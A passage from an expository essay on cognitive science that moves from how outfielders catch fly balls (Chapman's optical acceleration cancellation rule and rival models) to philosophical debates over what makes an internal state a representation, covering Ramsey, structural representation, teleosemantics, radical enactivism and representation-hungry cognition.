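which increases at a constant rate. Anywhere else, the rate changes. The table gives tan α for a ball with u = 15 m/s and T = 4 s, taking g as 10 m/s².

| Fielder's position | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 m too far forward | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

If the rise in tan α slows down, the ball will drop in front of the fielder, who should run forward. If it speeds up, the ball will go overhead and the fielder should run back. For a fielder who starts a distance d too far back and runs forward at the steady speed d/T, tan α = gt/(2(u + d/T)), which also increases at a constant rate. A fielder who runs so as to keep the rate constant will therefore meet the ball without knowing where or when it will land. This rule is called optical acceleration cancellation.

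McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers running forwards and backwards, and could not distinguish the acceleration of tan α from zero in 39 of the 42 catches they tested. The catchers varied their speed in ways that kept this acceleration near zero despite air resistance, whereas Chapman had suggested that catchers run at a constant speed. They were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to go. They ran more slowly when the ball went higher and took longer to travel a similar distance. McLeod and Dienes argue that people who knew where the ball would land would go there and wait.

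McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that people could see acceleration well enough to use Chapman's rule. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image rises in a straight line against the background, because people are good at noticing curves. In 28 catches by two students, 71% of the running paths curved as this rule predicts. *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* replies that fielders in a later study by Shaffer and McBeath were following Chapman's cue.

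Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, tested both rules against trajectory prediction. Brown University (2010) reports that twelve varsity baseball and softball players chased virtual balls in head-mounted displays. When the experimenters changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, the players responded as Chapman's rule predicts. Fielders' errors also support the rule. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) shows that the spin on some very high balls produces strange flight paths that would mislead a fielder using the rule, which could explain why even professionals sometimes dither beneath them.

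### Following the rule and predicting the ball

A fielder whose running fits the rule may still be predicting where the ball will land, and arriving just in time because that saves effort. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) works out the best path for an agent that is penalised for effort and for missing a target. If those are the only penalties, the agent should move at constant speed straight towards the target's predicted final position. By the formula above, a fielder doing this would also keep the acceleration of tan α at zero, at least without air resistance. If the agent is also penalised for being far from the target along the way, its best path comes to look like a chase. But in this model the agent still plans its entire course at the start, using information about how the target will move.

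In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated ball-catcher a noisy model of the ball's flight, a limited field of view and Usain Bolt's running speed. At every step, it used the model to plan the rest of its run, took one action, looked again and made a new plan. When it could watch the ball throughout, its runs fitted Chapman's rule, the straight-line rule and two related rules about as closely as human runs do, although it had not been programmed with any of them.

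When the ball went too far over the catcher's head to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked back later. It relied on its prediction while it could not see the ball, and none of the rules described its path. How often it looked depended on how reliable its predictions were and on how long its reactions took compared with the ball's flight. Belousov and colleagues conclude that people may be solving the same optimal control problem. But their result also fits a fielder who has learned a rule that takes little computation and, while the ball is in view, works about as well as planning.

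More recent evidence suggests that people use at least some knowledge of how balls fall. Chapman's rule works at any strength of gravity, so a fielder using it needs no estimate of gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had people chase virtual footballs under normal gravity or gravity 10% stronger or weaker. In their alternative model, the fielder continually estimates the remaining flight time from what can be seen, the ball's known size and the usual strength of gravity. If gravity is 10% weaker than the fielder assumes, the first estimate for a 3.5-second flight is 0.35 seconds too short. The participants' paths and timing fitted this model well. However, the task may have encouraged prediction, because the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to signal when it would arrive. Using a built-in value for gravity is also much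 simpler than simulating the whole flight.

Chapman's rule doesn't specify when a fielder should give up, either. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that the rule could not explain people's judgements of whether a ball was catchable, even when combined with limits on how fast people can run and accelerate.

The lamp, the song, the engine's speed, the falling circle and the ball in view all keep giving the agent a signal it can use, and each correction affects what it senses next. Success in these tasks does not show how an agent would manage without the signal, so Clark and Toribio object that the tasks are not "representation-hungry". Beer accepts that this is partly true, since the object in his task never leaves the agent's view. The sprinting catcher briefly loses sight of the ball, but the desert ant starts for home with its nest out of sight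 and has to get the direction from somewhere else.

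## What must an internal state do to count as a representation?

The internal state that gives the ant its direction is a representation by Bechtel's standard, but van Gelder would require more. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that most theorists had neglected this disagreement. They had tried to explain what gives a representation its content but had said little about what makes a state function as a representation.

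Ramsey called the neglected task of answering this question the *job description challenge*. Ward (2026) says in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that an answer must describe what the state does in causal or computational terms, and show how its content matters to what it does. The answer should also stay close to the everyday notion of representation, which covers maps, memories and hand signals, and be neither so weak that nearly everything passes nor so strong that useful cases fail.

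Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When someone asks how, the physiologist describes hormones and filtering units. This explains the filtering well but gives no reason to use the word "representation".

### Receptors

A *receptor* is a state that some condition reliably sets off. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond most strongly to small, dark, moving spots. These cells became known as bug detectors. Neuroscientists often describe such cells as representing whatever sets them off.

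Ramsey denies that a state represents a condition just because it reacts reliably to it. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. If reliable reaction were enough, he argues, the claim that thinking involves representations would amount only to the "remarkably boring thesis" that it involves states triggered by particular conditions. He regards receptors, the states that react in this way, as relays that pass on an effect.

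Fred Dretske had proposed a stricter standard, under which a state V represents a condition T if V indicates T and the system recruited V for that reason. V indicates T if T is more likely when V occurs, or P(T|V) > P(T). Ramsey thinks this is still too weak, because a system can rely on the link between V and T without using V to learn about T. Someone who plants a tree for afternoon shade relies on the link between its shadow and the sun's position only to keep cool, while someone who tells the time by the shadow uses it to learn where the sun is.

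Morgan replies to Ramsey that a receptor can help control an animal's behaviour and also inform the animal about its surroundings. For example, fruit flies' temperature-sensitive neurons help them avoid heat and may also inform them where the heat is. Ramsey's argument therefore shows at most that being a receptor is not enough to make something a representation. Some receptors could still be representations because of something else they do.

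Robert Rupert suggested in 2018 that a receptor represents when it contributes to intelligent behaviour as part of a system with distinctively cognitive processing, which the immune system presumably lacks. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, objects that Rupert never explains which processing is distinctively cognitive. Predictive coding, which many neuroscientists now attribute to the brain, began as a way to compress data, so it may not be distinctively cognitive.

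Ward also counts Rosa Cao among those who find Ramsey's dismissal too quick. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes several notions of representation, including neural activity that varies with something of interest and a state that carries information for a user. A neuroscientist who uses the word only in the first sense is not making the claim that Ramsey attacks.

### Standing in for something absent

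In 1991 John Haugeland proposed three conditions. The system must coordinate its behaviour with things that are not always reliably present to it. It must do so by having something else stand in for them and guide its behaviour. The stand-in must belong to a general scheme in which different possible states stand for different possible things.

The first condition is there because an agent in contact with a thing may be able to rely on the signal from it, as Braitenberg's cart relies on the lamp. The ant's home vector meets all three conditions. The nest is out of sight, the vector guides the ant's run in place of the nest, and other values of the vector would stand for other directions and distances. The single stored bit in the T-maze is a harder case. It stands in for a cue that has gone, but it is doubtful whether two possible states make a general scheme.

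Many philosophers require only that a state be able to occur when its object is absent. This has the advantage of allowing for error, since the state can occur at the wrong time. It also allows a visual state to represent a cup in plain view, provided the same state could occur without the cup.

### Tracking as a biological function

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain error in terms of a state's function. Natural selection can give an internal state the function of tracking something, just as it gave the heart the function of pumping blood. The state misrepresents when it fails to track what it should.

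Millikan and Neander disagree about what an internal state should track. Suppose an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. For Millikan, the meaning of the frog's signal depends on the part of the animal that uses it. Snapping benefited the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them, so the signal means roughly "food here" and is false in this case. Neander focuses instead on the part that produces the signal. The visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, so the signal is accurate even though the pellet isn't food.

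Both theories provide the standard of error that correlation lacks, but something can fail at its function without being mistaken about anything, as a heart does when it stops. Morgan reports that Millikan counts the flow of adrenaline as representing situations that call for strenuous activity, because it prepares the body for them. Kim Sterelny worried that Millikan's view would imply that saliva represents food.

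### Robust tracking and constancy

Sterelny's 2003 account starts from the fact that single cues can mislead, so a cockroach that runs from any puff of air is easy to fool. An animal engages in *robust tracking* if it can follow the same feature of the world by several cues, which lets it cope when one fails. Sterelny reserves the term *decoupled representation* for states that track something without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. An animal that has such a representation of where a rival is, for example, can attack, hide or take another path, depending on its needs.

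If an ant's home vector only steers the ant home, it is tied to one behaviour and so fails Sterelny's test for decoupling, even though it works when the nest is out of sight. Ward lists six pairs of things that philosophers have wanted decoupled, including stimulus from internal state and internal state from behaviour. Two philosophers who both require decoupling may therefore disagree about whether the home vector is a representation.

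In 2010, Tyler Burge proposed a criterion for representation in perception. A state concerns an object in the world, rather than just the stimulation of the animal's receptors, once the animal has *perceptual constancies*, such as the ability to tell light surfaces from dark ones under different lighting. White paper that reflects 80% of the light falling on it sends 80 units to the eye under a lamp of 100 units. Coal that reflects 5% also sends 80 units if the lamp is 16 times as bright. A cell that responds only to the amount of light cannot tell them apart, but a person usually can, because the visual system takes the lighting into account.

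But a simple meter that measures both the lamp and the paper and divides one reading by the other also gives the same answer under both lamps. Burge can deny that the meter has a constancy, since he defines constancies as capacities to *represent* something as the same. That definition presupposes the notion it was supposed to clarify, and Burge accepts that constancy cannot serve as an independent criterion. Ward also objects that moving an object a millimetre farther away changes the stimulation slightly, so somebody has to decide how large a change must leave the state unaffected.

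### States that work like maps

Many philosophers now think that the clearest answer to Ramsey is *structural representation*, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. In symbols, a function f assigns a thing to each internal state, and

V(v₁, v₂) ↔ H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

The relation V holds between two internal states, v₁ and v₂, exactly when the relation H holds between the things they correspond to. On an underground map, v₁ and v₂ could be two dots, V could be "joined by a line" and H could be "joined by a track".

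Such matches are very easy to find. The underground matches the map as well as the map matches the underground, and Morgan notes that the map might also match the connections among some neurons in the reader's brain. Paweł Gładziejewski therefore requires more than a match. On his account, as Facchin presents it, an internal state is a structural representation of something if

1. its structure corresponds to that of the thing;
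2. the system exploits this correspondence to guide its actions towards the thing;
3. the state can do this without causal contact with the thing; and
4. the system can detect when the state is in error.

An ordinary map meets all four conditions. A traveller can use one to plan a walk through a city they have never visited, and can stop trusting it after getting lost.

The first condition is needed because guiding action is too easy a test on its own. In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski criticises theories on which any state that guides behaviour towards a thing represents it. Those theories would count a simple switch that makes a creature approach food and avoid predators as a representation, but he thinks such a state does nothing recognisably representational. The second condition stops the underground from representing its map,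 because nobody uses the tunnels to find their way around the map.

The fourth condition, from Mark Bickhard, is that the animal must be able to detect errors in its own representation. It cannot compare the representation directly with the world, and checking it against a second representation would require a third to check the second, and so on. But it can notice that an action has failed. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes, which gives this condition practical importance. Facchin observes, however, that a failed action does not always mean the representation is wrong, because the animal may have misread an accurate one.

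The condition also excludes some cases that Ramsey accepts. He describes a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation of the road. If someone straightened the road, though, the car would drive off it and be unable to detect the error.

### Can a receptor meet all four conditions?

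Facchin argues that some receptors do, and that Gładziejewski's conditions therefore fail to answer Ramsey.

The bimetal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets hotter, so the order of its lengths corresponds to the order of the temperatures. Defenders of structural representation reply that the thermostat does not exploit this order, because it would work just as well if the lengths were scrambled, as long as each length still went with one temperature and had the right effect on the heating.

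Facchin answers that one order cannot be scrambled, the order in which the strip's states occur. If the room goes from cool to mild to hot, the strip must pass through its "cool", "mild" and "hot" states in the same order and at the same times, or the heating will go wrong. Every working receptor therefore exploits at least a correspondence in time.

Two robots illustrate the other two conditions. Inman Harvey and colleagues evolved a robot that had to keep a moving target in view. When it lost the target, a touch receptor that fed its own noisy output back into itself made the robot spin round and search. The receptor was therefore guiding behaviour towards a target the robot had no contact with. Simon Bovet's robot compared the signal from each sense with the signal predicted from its other senses, and the mismatch drove its motors. It learned to find a reward in a T-maze, starting each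 run out of contact with the reward. Facchin concludes that its receptors met all four conditions.

He adds an imaginary smoke detector. A fire produces ordinary smoke, which rises to a detector on the ceiling, and a heavy toxic smoke, which stays near the floor after the fire is out. While the alarm rings, it charges a capacitor, which then keeps the alarm ringing for a while after the fire. A longer fire leaves both more heavy smoke and more charge, so with well-chosen parts the alarm stops when the heavy smoke has cleared. The charge corresponds to the amount of heavy smoke and controls the alarm, although the heavy smoke never reaches the detector. A timer and a heat sensor can even detect false alarms, by switching off the alarm if the room never gets hot, but the capacitor is still only acting as a battery.

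The weakest step is the correspondence in time. The strip passes through its states in the right order at the right times just by being in the right state at each moment. No part of the thermostat responds to how one state is related to another, whereas a traveller who measures the distance between two dots is responding to a relation between them. Facchin replies that he knows of no independent reason to exclude relations in time. That is a fair objection to the four conditions as Gładziejewski words them, but the thermostat and the traveller still differ.

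Morgan also thinks that receptors and structural representations are the same thing, but concludes that both may well be representations. He points out that a dashboard oil light is as much a measuring instrument as a fuel gauge, although it distinguishes only two conditions. He denies that either kind of state is distinctively mental, since plants have internal clocks that match the cycle of day and night and guide what they do.

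In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) offer defenders of S-representation several responses. Defenders could look for a fifth condition, although nobody has proposed a good one, or describe in more detail the kind of correspondence that maps involve. They could treat representation as a matter of degree. Or they could accept that a few unusually elaborate receptors are representations, which would not commit them to saying that every firing neuron is one.

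Facchin resists that last option. He sees no reason why adding the timer and the heat sensor should turn the capacitor into a representation, since they don't change how the capacitor works. That doesn't seem to follow, because a part can gain a new role without changing, as a stick does when someone uses it as a lever. But his objection does show that defenders need to explain why detecting errors should matter so much.

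### What does the correspondence contribute?

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, distinguishes five readings of the idea that a system "uses" a correspondence.

On the loosest reading, the correspondence between internal states and the world only has to help explain why each separate state is useful. Ordinary receptors would then qualify, such as a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it detects a bat's ultrasound.

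The next reading requires the system to use the *relations* between its states. Artiga suggests testing this by altering the relation while each state still goes with the right thing. Suppose the cricket's cell normally fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off. If an experimenter raised the ratio to 100, the cricket would escape from bats just as well, so it was not using the relation. Bees that learn to associate a colour with nectar pass the test, because they do well only if the link between their two internal states matches a dependable link between the colour and the nectar. But this mechanism is simple too, perhaps no more than two connected receptors.

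A stricter reading, which Artiga takes from Nicholas Shea, requires some component that responds to the relation itself. In one theory of vision, for example, the neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when a single object is both, and other neurons detect the timing. Artiga's fourth reading also requires the system to perform varied mathematical operations on its states. An insect may do this when it compares its present view with a view it stored while beside some food, and moves to reduce the difference.

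The fifth adds use *offline*, when current input is not driving the process. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing *place cells*, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one area. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, so the pattern of activation corresponds to the layout of the surroundings. Before a rat sets off, the cells for places along its route can fire in the order it will pass them. Following Shea, Artiga supposes that rats use these sequences to choose the shortest route.

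He then poses a dilemma. The loose readings include simple mechanisms that defenders wanted to keep out, while the strict readings exclude them, but perhaps only because of the added features. A state that works offline, for example, would look like a representation even if no one mentioned correspondence. The features also don't always occur together. A daily clock works offline, since it can keep time for days without light, but it has nothing like the rat's map.

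Artiga is right that correspondence alone does not make a state a representation. In the rat, offline activity may be what persuades people to call the state a representation, but that activity is useful only because of the correspondence. Running through a sequence of cells in advance would not help the rat choose a route if the order of the cells did not match the order of the places.

### Starting from what the system achieves

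Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows both correlation and structural correspondence to provide content. He begins with an outcome that a system produces robustly, across various inputs and circumstances. Natural selection, learning, the organism's own survival or, for a machine, deliberate design must also have helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it. A state's content then comes from whichever relation to the world explains how the system achieves the outcome. For the frog's detector that relation is a correlation with prey, and for the rat's map it is the correspondence with the layout of places.

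This account explains why content is worth mentioning, because accurate states help to explain success and inaccurate ones failure. It is also rather generous, since even the strip in a thermostat seems to qualify. The thermostat keeps a room near 20°C in all sorts of weather, and engineers put the strip in it for that purpose. But the account excludes some states that guide behaviour well. If an exact duplicate of a rat came into existence by chance, its internal map would have no content at first, even though it would guide the duplicate through a maze as well as the original's did.

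### States that direct action

Most of these criteria concern states that describe the world. They do not fit the states Ward discusses, which direct what a system does. For example, an intention to buy bread need not track any bread.

Ward calls a state that sets off a fixed behaviour a *trigger*. A motor neuron's firing, for example, makes a muscle contract but is not a command to contract. On her account, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead to grasping with different fingers, or from different starting positions of the hand. The activity would still meet this condition if the monkey always grasped in the same way, provided that the monkey would adjust if something blocked its arm. The state must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes in it produce small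 changes in the outcome. This excludes activity that merely keeps the monkey balanced while it reaches.

By this standard, the arms of Watt's governor do not represent a command to open the valve, because they can move the valve in only one way. A honeybee's dance does qualify, because it sends other bees to a particular place and they adjust their flight to the wind to get there.

The difficulty is deciding when two behaviours are different. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are different behaviours, the heart's activity seems to represent the command to circulate blood. Ward suggests that how finely we divide behaviour could depend on the purpose of the explanation, but admits that a state might then be a representation for one researcher and not for another. She also suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that receives the state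 treats them differently.

The same difficulty affects the connection weights that made Ziemke and Thieme's robot follow the left-hand wall. The robot's wheels presumably turned at different speeds as its distance from the wall changed. The weights direct the wall-following if each combination of speeds is a separate behaviour, but only trigger it if wall-following is a single behaviour.

### Representations that belong to an agent

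All these criteria test states one at a time. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that this is not enough when the system is an agent. Suppose one part of a robot represents its charger as on the left and another part represents it as on the right. Both states may qualify when judged separately. But according to Sprevak and Fallon, Shea holds that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense, and that the agent needs a mechanism to keep them coherent. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, adds that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to provide for consistency and unity of purpose through design or training.

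Dennett's view of belief and desire already includes this coherence, but those who think of representations as real internal parts have to add it as a requirement. The requirement does not help to decide whether a frog's retinal cell represents anything, because a cell is not an agent, but it does limit what anyone can infer about the frog from a list of its cells.

### Three systems compared

The table applies the criteria to a bimetal strip without Facchin's additions, the frog's retinal cells and the rat's place cells. Most of the criteria for descriptive states count the rat's map as a representation, and most exclude the strip. They give different results for the frog's cells, depending on whether they emphasise what a state is for or how flexibly the animal can use it.

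| Criterion | Bimetal strip | Frog's prey detector | Rat's spatial map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in for something absent (Haugeland) | No | No; it needs something moving in view | Yes |
| Has the function of tracking something (Millikan, Neander) | Only by human design | Yes, but they disagree about what it tracks | Yes |
| Tracks by several cues and serves many behaviours (Sterelny) | No | No | Yes |
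| Shows perceptual constancy (Burge) | No | No; it responds to the size of the image, not of the object | Probably; a cell can mark the same place from different views |
| Meets the four conditions for structural representation | No; it lacks decoupling and error detection | No, for the same reasons | Yes, if the rat plans with it and corrects it after mistakes |
| Explains how the system robustly succeeds (Shea's 2018 book) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
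| Can bring about one outcome through different behaviours (Ward) | No | Only if turning and snapping count as different behaviours | Does not apply to the map, but a state that sets the rat's goal could pass |

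## Why do some theorists deny that basic cognition represents anything?

The criteria for representation give different results for the frog, but under all of them an animal without language could have an internal state that is true or false of something. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the radical enactivists, reject this in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that *basic cognition*, which includes perceiving, reaching, grasping and following another's gaze, involves no content. In their view, a frog directs its snap at a fly, but nothing inside the frog describes the fly, correctly or incorrectly.

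### From correlation to content

*Radicalizing Enactivism?*, on The Brains Blog, is the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's critical review of Hutto and Myin's book, followed by a long exchange in which they restate their case. The argument, illustrated with a tree and a frog, is as follows.

1. A state has content only if it has conditions of satisfaction, meaning that the world could either be as the state requires or fail to be. The content may be much more primitive than that of a sentence.
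2. Correlation does not supply such conditions. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but there is nothing for them to get wrong.
3. Adding a history of selection does not supply them either. Evolution may have preserved a state in frogs because it varied with the presence of flies and made the tongue shoot out. But selection would have favoured the same causes and effects whether or not the state meant "fly".
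4. Nobody has yet found another natural ingredient that would do the job, so nobody has shown that basic cognition has content.

Hutto and Myin call this gap the hard problem of content. Hutto argues that without a working theory of content, nobody can show that representational explanations are better than the alternatives, so researchers should develop both. He denies that the problem conclusively rules out representation.

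The usual reply comes from *teleosemantics*, the family of theories, including Millikan's and Neander's, that derive content from biological function. In the same exchange, Cameron Buckner defends Dretske's version, in which learning, like evolution, can give a state its function. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on. One of its neural states, rather than another, comes to control the pressing because it varied with the light during training. What the state indicated therefore explains how it acquired its function, and that function sets a standard the state can fail to meet.

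Hutto objects that selection does not determine what the state is supposed to indicate. A signal that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and the frog's signal raises the same problem. Buckner answers that, for Dretske, the content is the most specific information the signal carries. This does not separate properties that necessarily go together, such as being a rabbit and being a set of undetached rabbit parts. Buckner accepts that a simple concept cannot distinguish these, but knows of no psychologist who has needed it to.

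Accepting that seems reasonable, because an imprecise content is still a content. Myin's objection is harder to answer. If a match between an internal state and the world is enough to produce the behaviour, then a match without content would produce it too, and the theorist would have less to explain. A teleosemanticist can reply that content is just the match and its history, as being a heart is just having a certain structure and function. But then the two sides disagree only about whether the word "content" applies to what happens in the frog.

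### Is the dispute about a word?

Piccinini complains on The Brains Blog that the dispute is only about a word. Cognitive scientists call certain states representations, and since Hutto and Myin dislike the word, he offers to call them "schmepresentations" instead. Hutto replies that the choice matters because, if Dretske's theory works, he and Myin are wrong about which properties are involved in cognition, rather than about a word.

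The complaint is fair as far as prediction goes, since both sides expect the frog to snap at a moving pellet. They differ in how they can explain the wasted snap. A teleosemanticist can say that the frog was wrong about the pellet, while a radical enactivist can say only that a response which usually gets frogs food failed this time.

Piccinini also argues that the hard problem of content proves too much. Hutto and Myin accept that people who use language have thoughts with content, but if nothing natural can supply content, it is unclear how language could. According to Steiner's *Enacting anti-representationalism* (2014), they answer that shared social practices supply it. They still have to explain why a community can create a standard of truth by correcting how its members use a word, when natural selection, which also weeds out some responses, cannot. Steiner, who rejects representationalism,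 objects that people learn to perceive and handle things within a culture, so Hutto and Myin's own account may leave very little basic cognition in adult humans.

### Autopoietic and ecological versions

According to Hutto, approaches that aim to replace representation all oppose the idea that cognition essentially consists in gathering and transforming information to represent the world. They argue against it in different ways. *Autopoietic enactivism*, which descends from Varela's work, starts from what it is to be alive. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, describe a living cell as a network of processes that keep each other going. Reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals they need. Each process would run down without the others, so the cell has to keep working to continue to exist.

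On this view, the cell has goals of its own. Sucrose is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive, while a thermostat's target temperature comes from whoever set it. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that systems like thermostats and computers need programmed goals and representations, but living systems do not.

The first half of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. A bacterium may well have its own reasons for reaching sugar, but it still needs some way to find the sugar. *E. coli* compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, so even this simple organism has to store something. The theory does give living things a standard of success that doesn't come from a designer. But that standard applies to what the organism does, as the payoffs did for the jellyfish, and it doesn't follow that any state of the organism is true or false.

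Not all enactivists who base their account of cognition on life reject representation as fully as Hutto and Myin do. Steiner notes that Evan Thompson is sympathetic to one representational theory of mental imagery, and that Alva Noë, writing with Kevin O'Regan, accepted that the visual system stores and uses information. They oppose the idea of a detailed inner picture cut off from action.

Ecological psychologists, who follow Gibson, explain more of behaviour by the animal's surroundings. Their central concept is the *affordance*, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer, such as sitting on a chair. Some early autopoietic writers, by contrast, treated the environment mainly as a source of disturbances and compared the brain to a submarine navigator who sees only instrument readings. Kiverstein and Rietveld want to combine the two approaches, so that the organism's needs determine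 which affordances matter to it.

### The absent and the abstract

Gibson's approach works best when the animal can see what it is dealing with. Golonka, in *Ecological Representations*, says that ecological psychologists, by rejecting representations, have lost a straightforward way to discuss behaviour that depends on things distant in space or time.

In *Doing without representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio grant that Brooks's robots and similar machines manage without representations. They object that in every such case the surroundings provide a signal that can guide the behaviour directly. They argue that much cognition is "representation-hungry" because it has no such signal available, and they describe two kinds of case.

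The first concerns *absent* things, which send the agent no signal it can use. Someone who buys coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast is acting to get a cup of coffee that does not exist yet. The second concerns what Clark and Toribio call *abstract* things, which do send signals, but the signals share no physical feature. For example, no pattern of light or sound marks the pope's ring, robes and staff as his, so anyone who treats them alike must somehow group very different inputs together.

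Clark and Toribio say that a representation-free explanation of such cases is conceivable, though critics often read their argument as saying that these cases make representation necessary. They claim that nobody has yet provided such an explanation, and that success with simpler tasks is no reason to expect one.

### Does absence make a difference?

Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that the case for representation is no stronger when behaviour concerns something absent or abstract. They imagine someone who has walked around a sideboard in the hallway for years. One day the sideboard is gone, but the lights are off, so the person walks the same curve. If the earlier walks involved no representation, removing the sideboard does not introduce one.

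That shows that absence alone is not enough. But the sideboard's absence poses no problem because the walker no longer needs to respond to it. An ant has to run towards its nest, whichever direction that is, without being able to see it. Degenaar and Myin anticipate that their example may seem contrived, and turn to mental imagery, where the object is normally absent. If seeing something consists in exploring it with the eyes and body, with no inner picture, then imagining it could be a partial re-enactment of that exploration. People do make some of the same eye movements when imagining an object as when looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image.

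Their reply about abstract things is that different inputs can converge on one internal state without making it a representation. A hand, a puff of air and a magnet can all move a small piece of iron, but its movement does not represent the three causes. This is correct, but it leaves open what else the state must do to count as a representation.

Degenaar and Myin conclude that cognition about absent things needs representations only if perception already does. This is an incomplete answer to Clark and Toribio. It shows that the inference from absence to representation is not conclusive, but they did not claim that it was. They asked for an explanation, and re-enactment is at best the start of one, because something has to determine which past experience a person re-enacts, and when.

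Kiverstein and Rietveld deny that there is a sharp line between simple and sophisticated cognition. A bacterium deals with what lies slightly ahead when it swims away from a noxious substance, and more complex agents do the same over longer stretches of space and time. Someone who enters a library silences their phone before reaching the reading room, and an expert ice climber prepares for the whole route as well as for the next hold. Kiverstein and Rietveld explain each case as a skilful response to many connected affordances at once.

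These descriptions are plausible, but in both cases something present, the library or the ice, prompts the behaviour. A person deciding at home whether to go climbing next month has much less to respond to. Kiverstein and Rietveld say they have not dealt with every part of the challenge and mainly aim to offer a different way of thinking about it.

### Is the missing information somewhere nearby?

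In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin rejects the challenge's assumption that if a thing gives the agent no usable signal, its surroundings generally don't provide the information either. For example, Benedetta, who has never been to Milan, lands at an airport about 60 km from the cathedral. She cannot see the cathedral and has no mental map of the way there. She follows signs to the train, reads a metro map, counts three stops on the yellow line and climbs the stairs to find the cathedral in front of her.

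Facchin collects many more cases. Bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have already searched. One case involving abstract things is a neural network from 1988 that learned to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echo separates the two, yet a version of the network with no middle layer, and therefore no internal units that might represent anything, was highly accurate.

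Facchin claims only that the challenge gives no reason to suppose Benedetta has representations, not that she lacks them. The obvious objection is that signs help only someone who can read them and remembers where she is going. Facchin answers that anyone who raises this objection is asking for an account of Benedetta's brain, which is a different task from defending the assumption about her surroundings.

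Even if the assumption is false in general, the challenge still applies to people who say that *no* cognition involves representation, because it needs only some cases in which the surroundings lack the information. Facchin sets dreaming aside as exceptional, but one exception is enough to refute their claim. Animals can also fail to use information that is available. The displaced balbyter ants, for example, at first ignored landmarks that were good enough to steer by.

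Clark and Toribio use macaques as an example of a hard case. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, and other macaques avoid fighting it. They keep avoiding it long after the grooming has ended, which suggests that they remember what they saw. Facchin points out that monkeys that groom each other also tend to stay close together, and that a monkey's rank is often plain from its posture and behaviour, so a macaque might simply avoid whoever is usually near a dominant female.

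Both explanations fit the behaviour as Clark and Toribio describe it, but an experiment could distinguish them. Suppose a macaque saw A but not B groom the female yesterday. Today A and B sit equally far from her, behave alike and carry no trace of her scent. If the macaque avoids both equally, Facchin's explanation looks better. If it avoids only A, nothing in the present scene can explain the difference, so the choice must depend on something stored inside the macaque, as in the T-maze.

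The second result would show that an internal trace guides the behaviour, but Hutto and Myin could accept the trace and still deny that it has content.

Facchin also argues that representationalists should regard the challenge as already met. They usually say that vision is representation-hungry, because a sphere can cast the same image on the retina as another sphere twice as large and twice as far away. Clark and Toribio concede that simple robots coordinate sensing and movement without representations, so critics seem to have already explained a representation-hungry task. But this argument conflates two tasks, since a representationalist can grant that Braitenberg's cart reaches a lamp without representing it and still think that recognising a football at any distance requires representations.

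### Plans

Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that planning would still require representations even if the critics can explain imagery and memory without them. Suppose you decide in January to take a beach holiday in April, but haven't chosen the place or dates. Over the next weeks you fill in the details, and eventually you get up early to catch a plane. Thinking about April is cognition about something absent, but it lasts only a few minutes, while the plan has to guide what you do for months as circumstances change.

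Schlosser goes through five things that critics might use to explain this.

- *Affordances* explain how present surroundings guide action, but the plan guides you largely independently of them.
- *Re-enactment* would mean going through your reasons again, and nobody needs to do that at every step on the way to the airport.
- *Habits* cannot explain a kind of holiday you have never taken before. Deciding might instead create a new *disposition*, such as to invite a friend to dinner on next seeing her. But "somewhere with beautiful beaches" does not yet specify any particular act to be disposed to.
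- *Skills learned from other people*, such as counting on one's fingers, can turn into mental skills. Whatever a person then has inside must be either a set of dispositions, which Schlosser has already rejected, or a representation.
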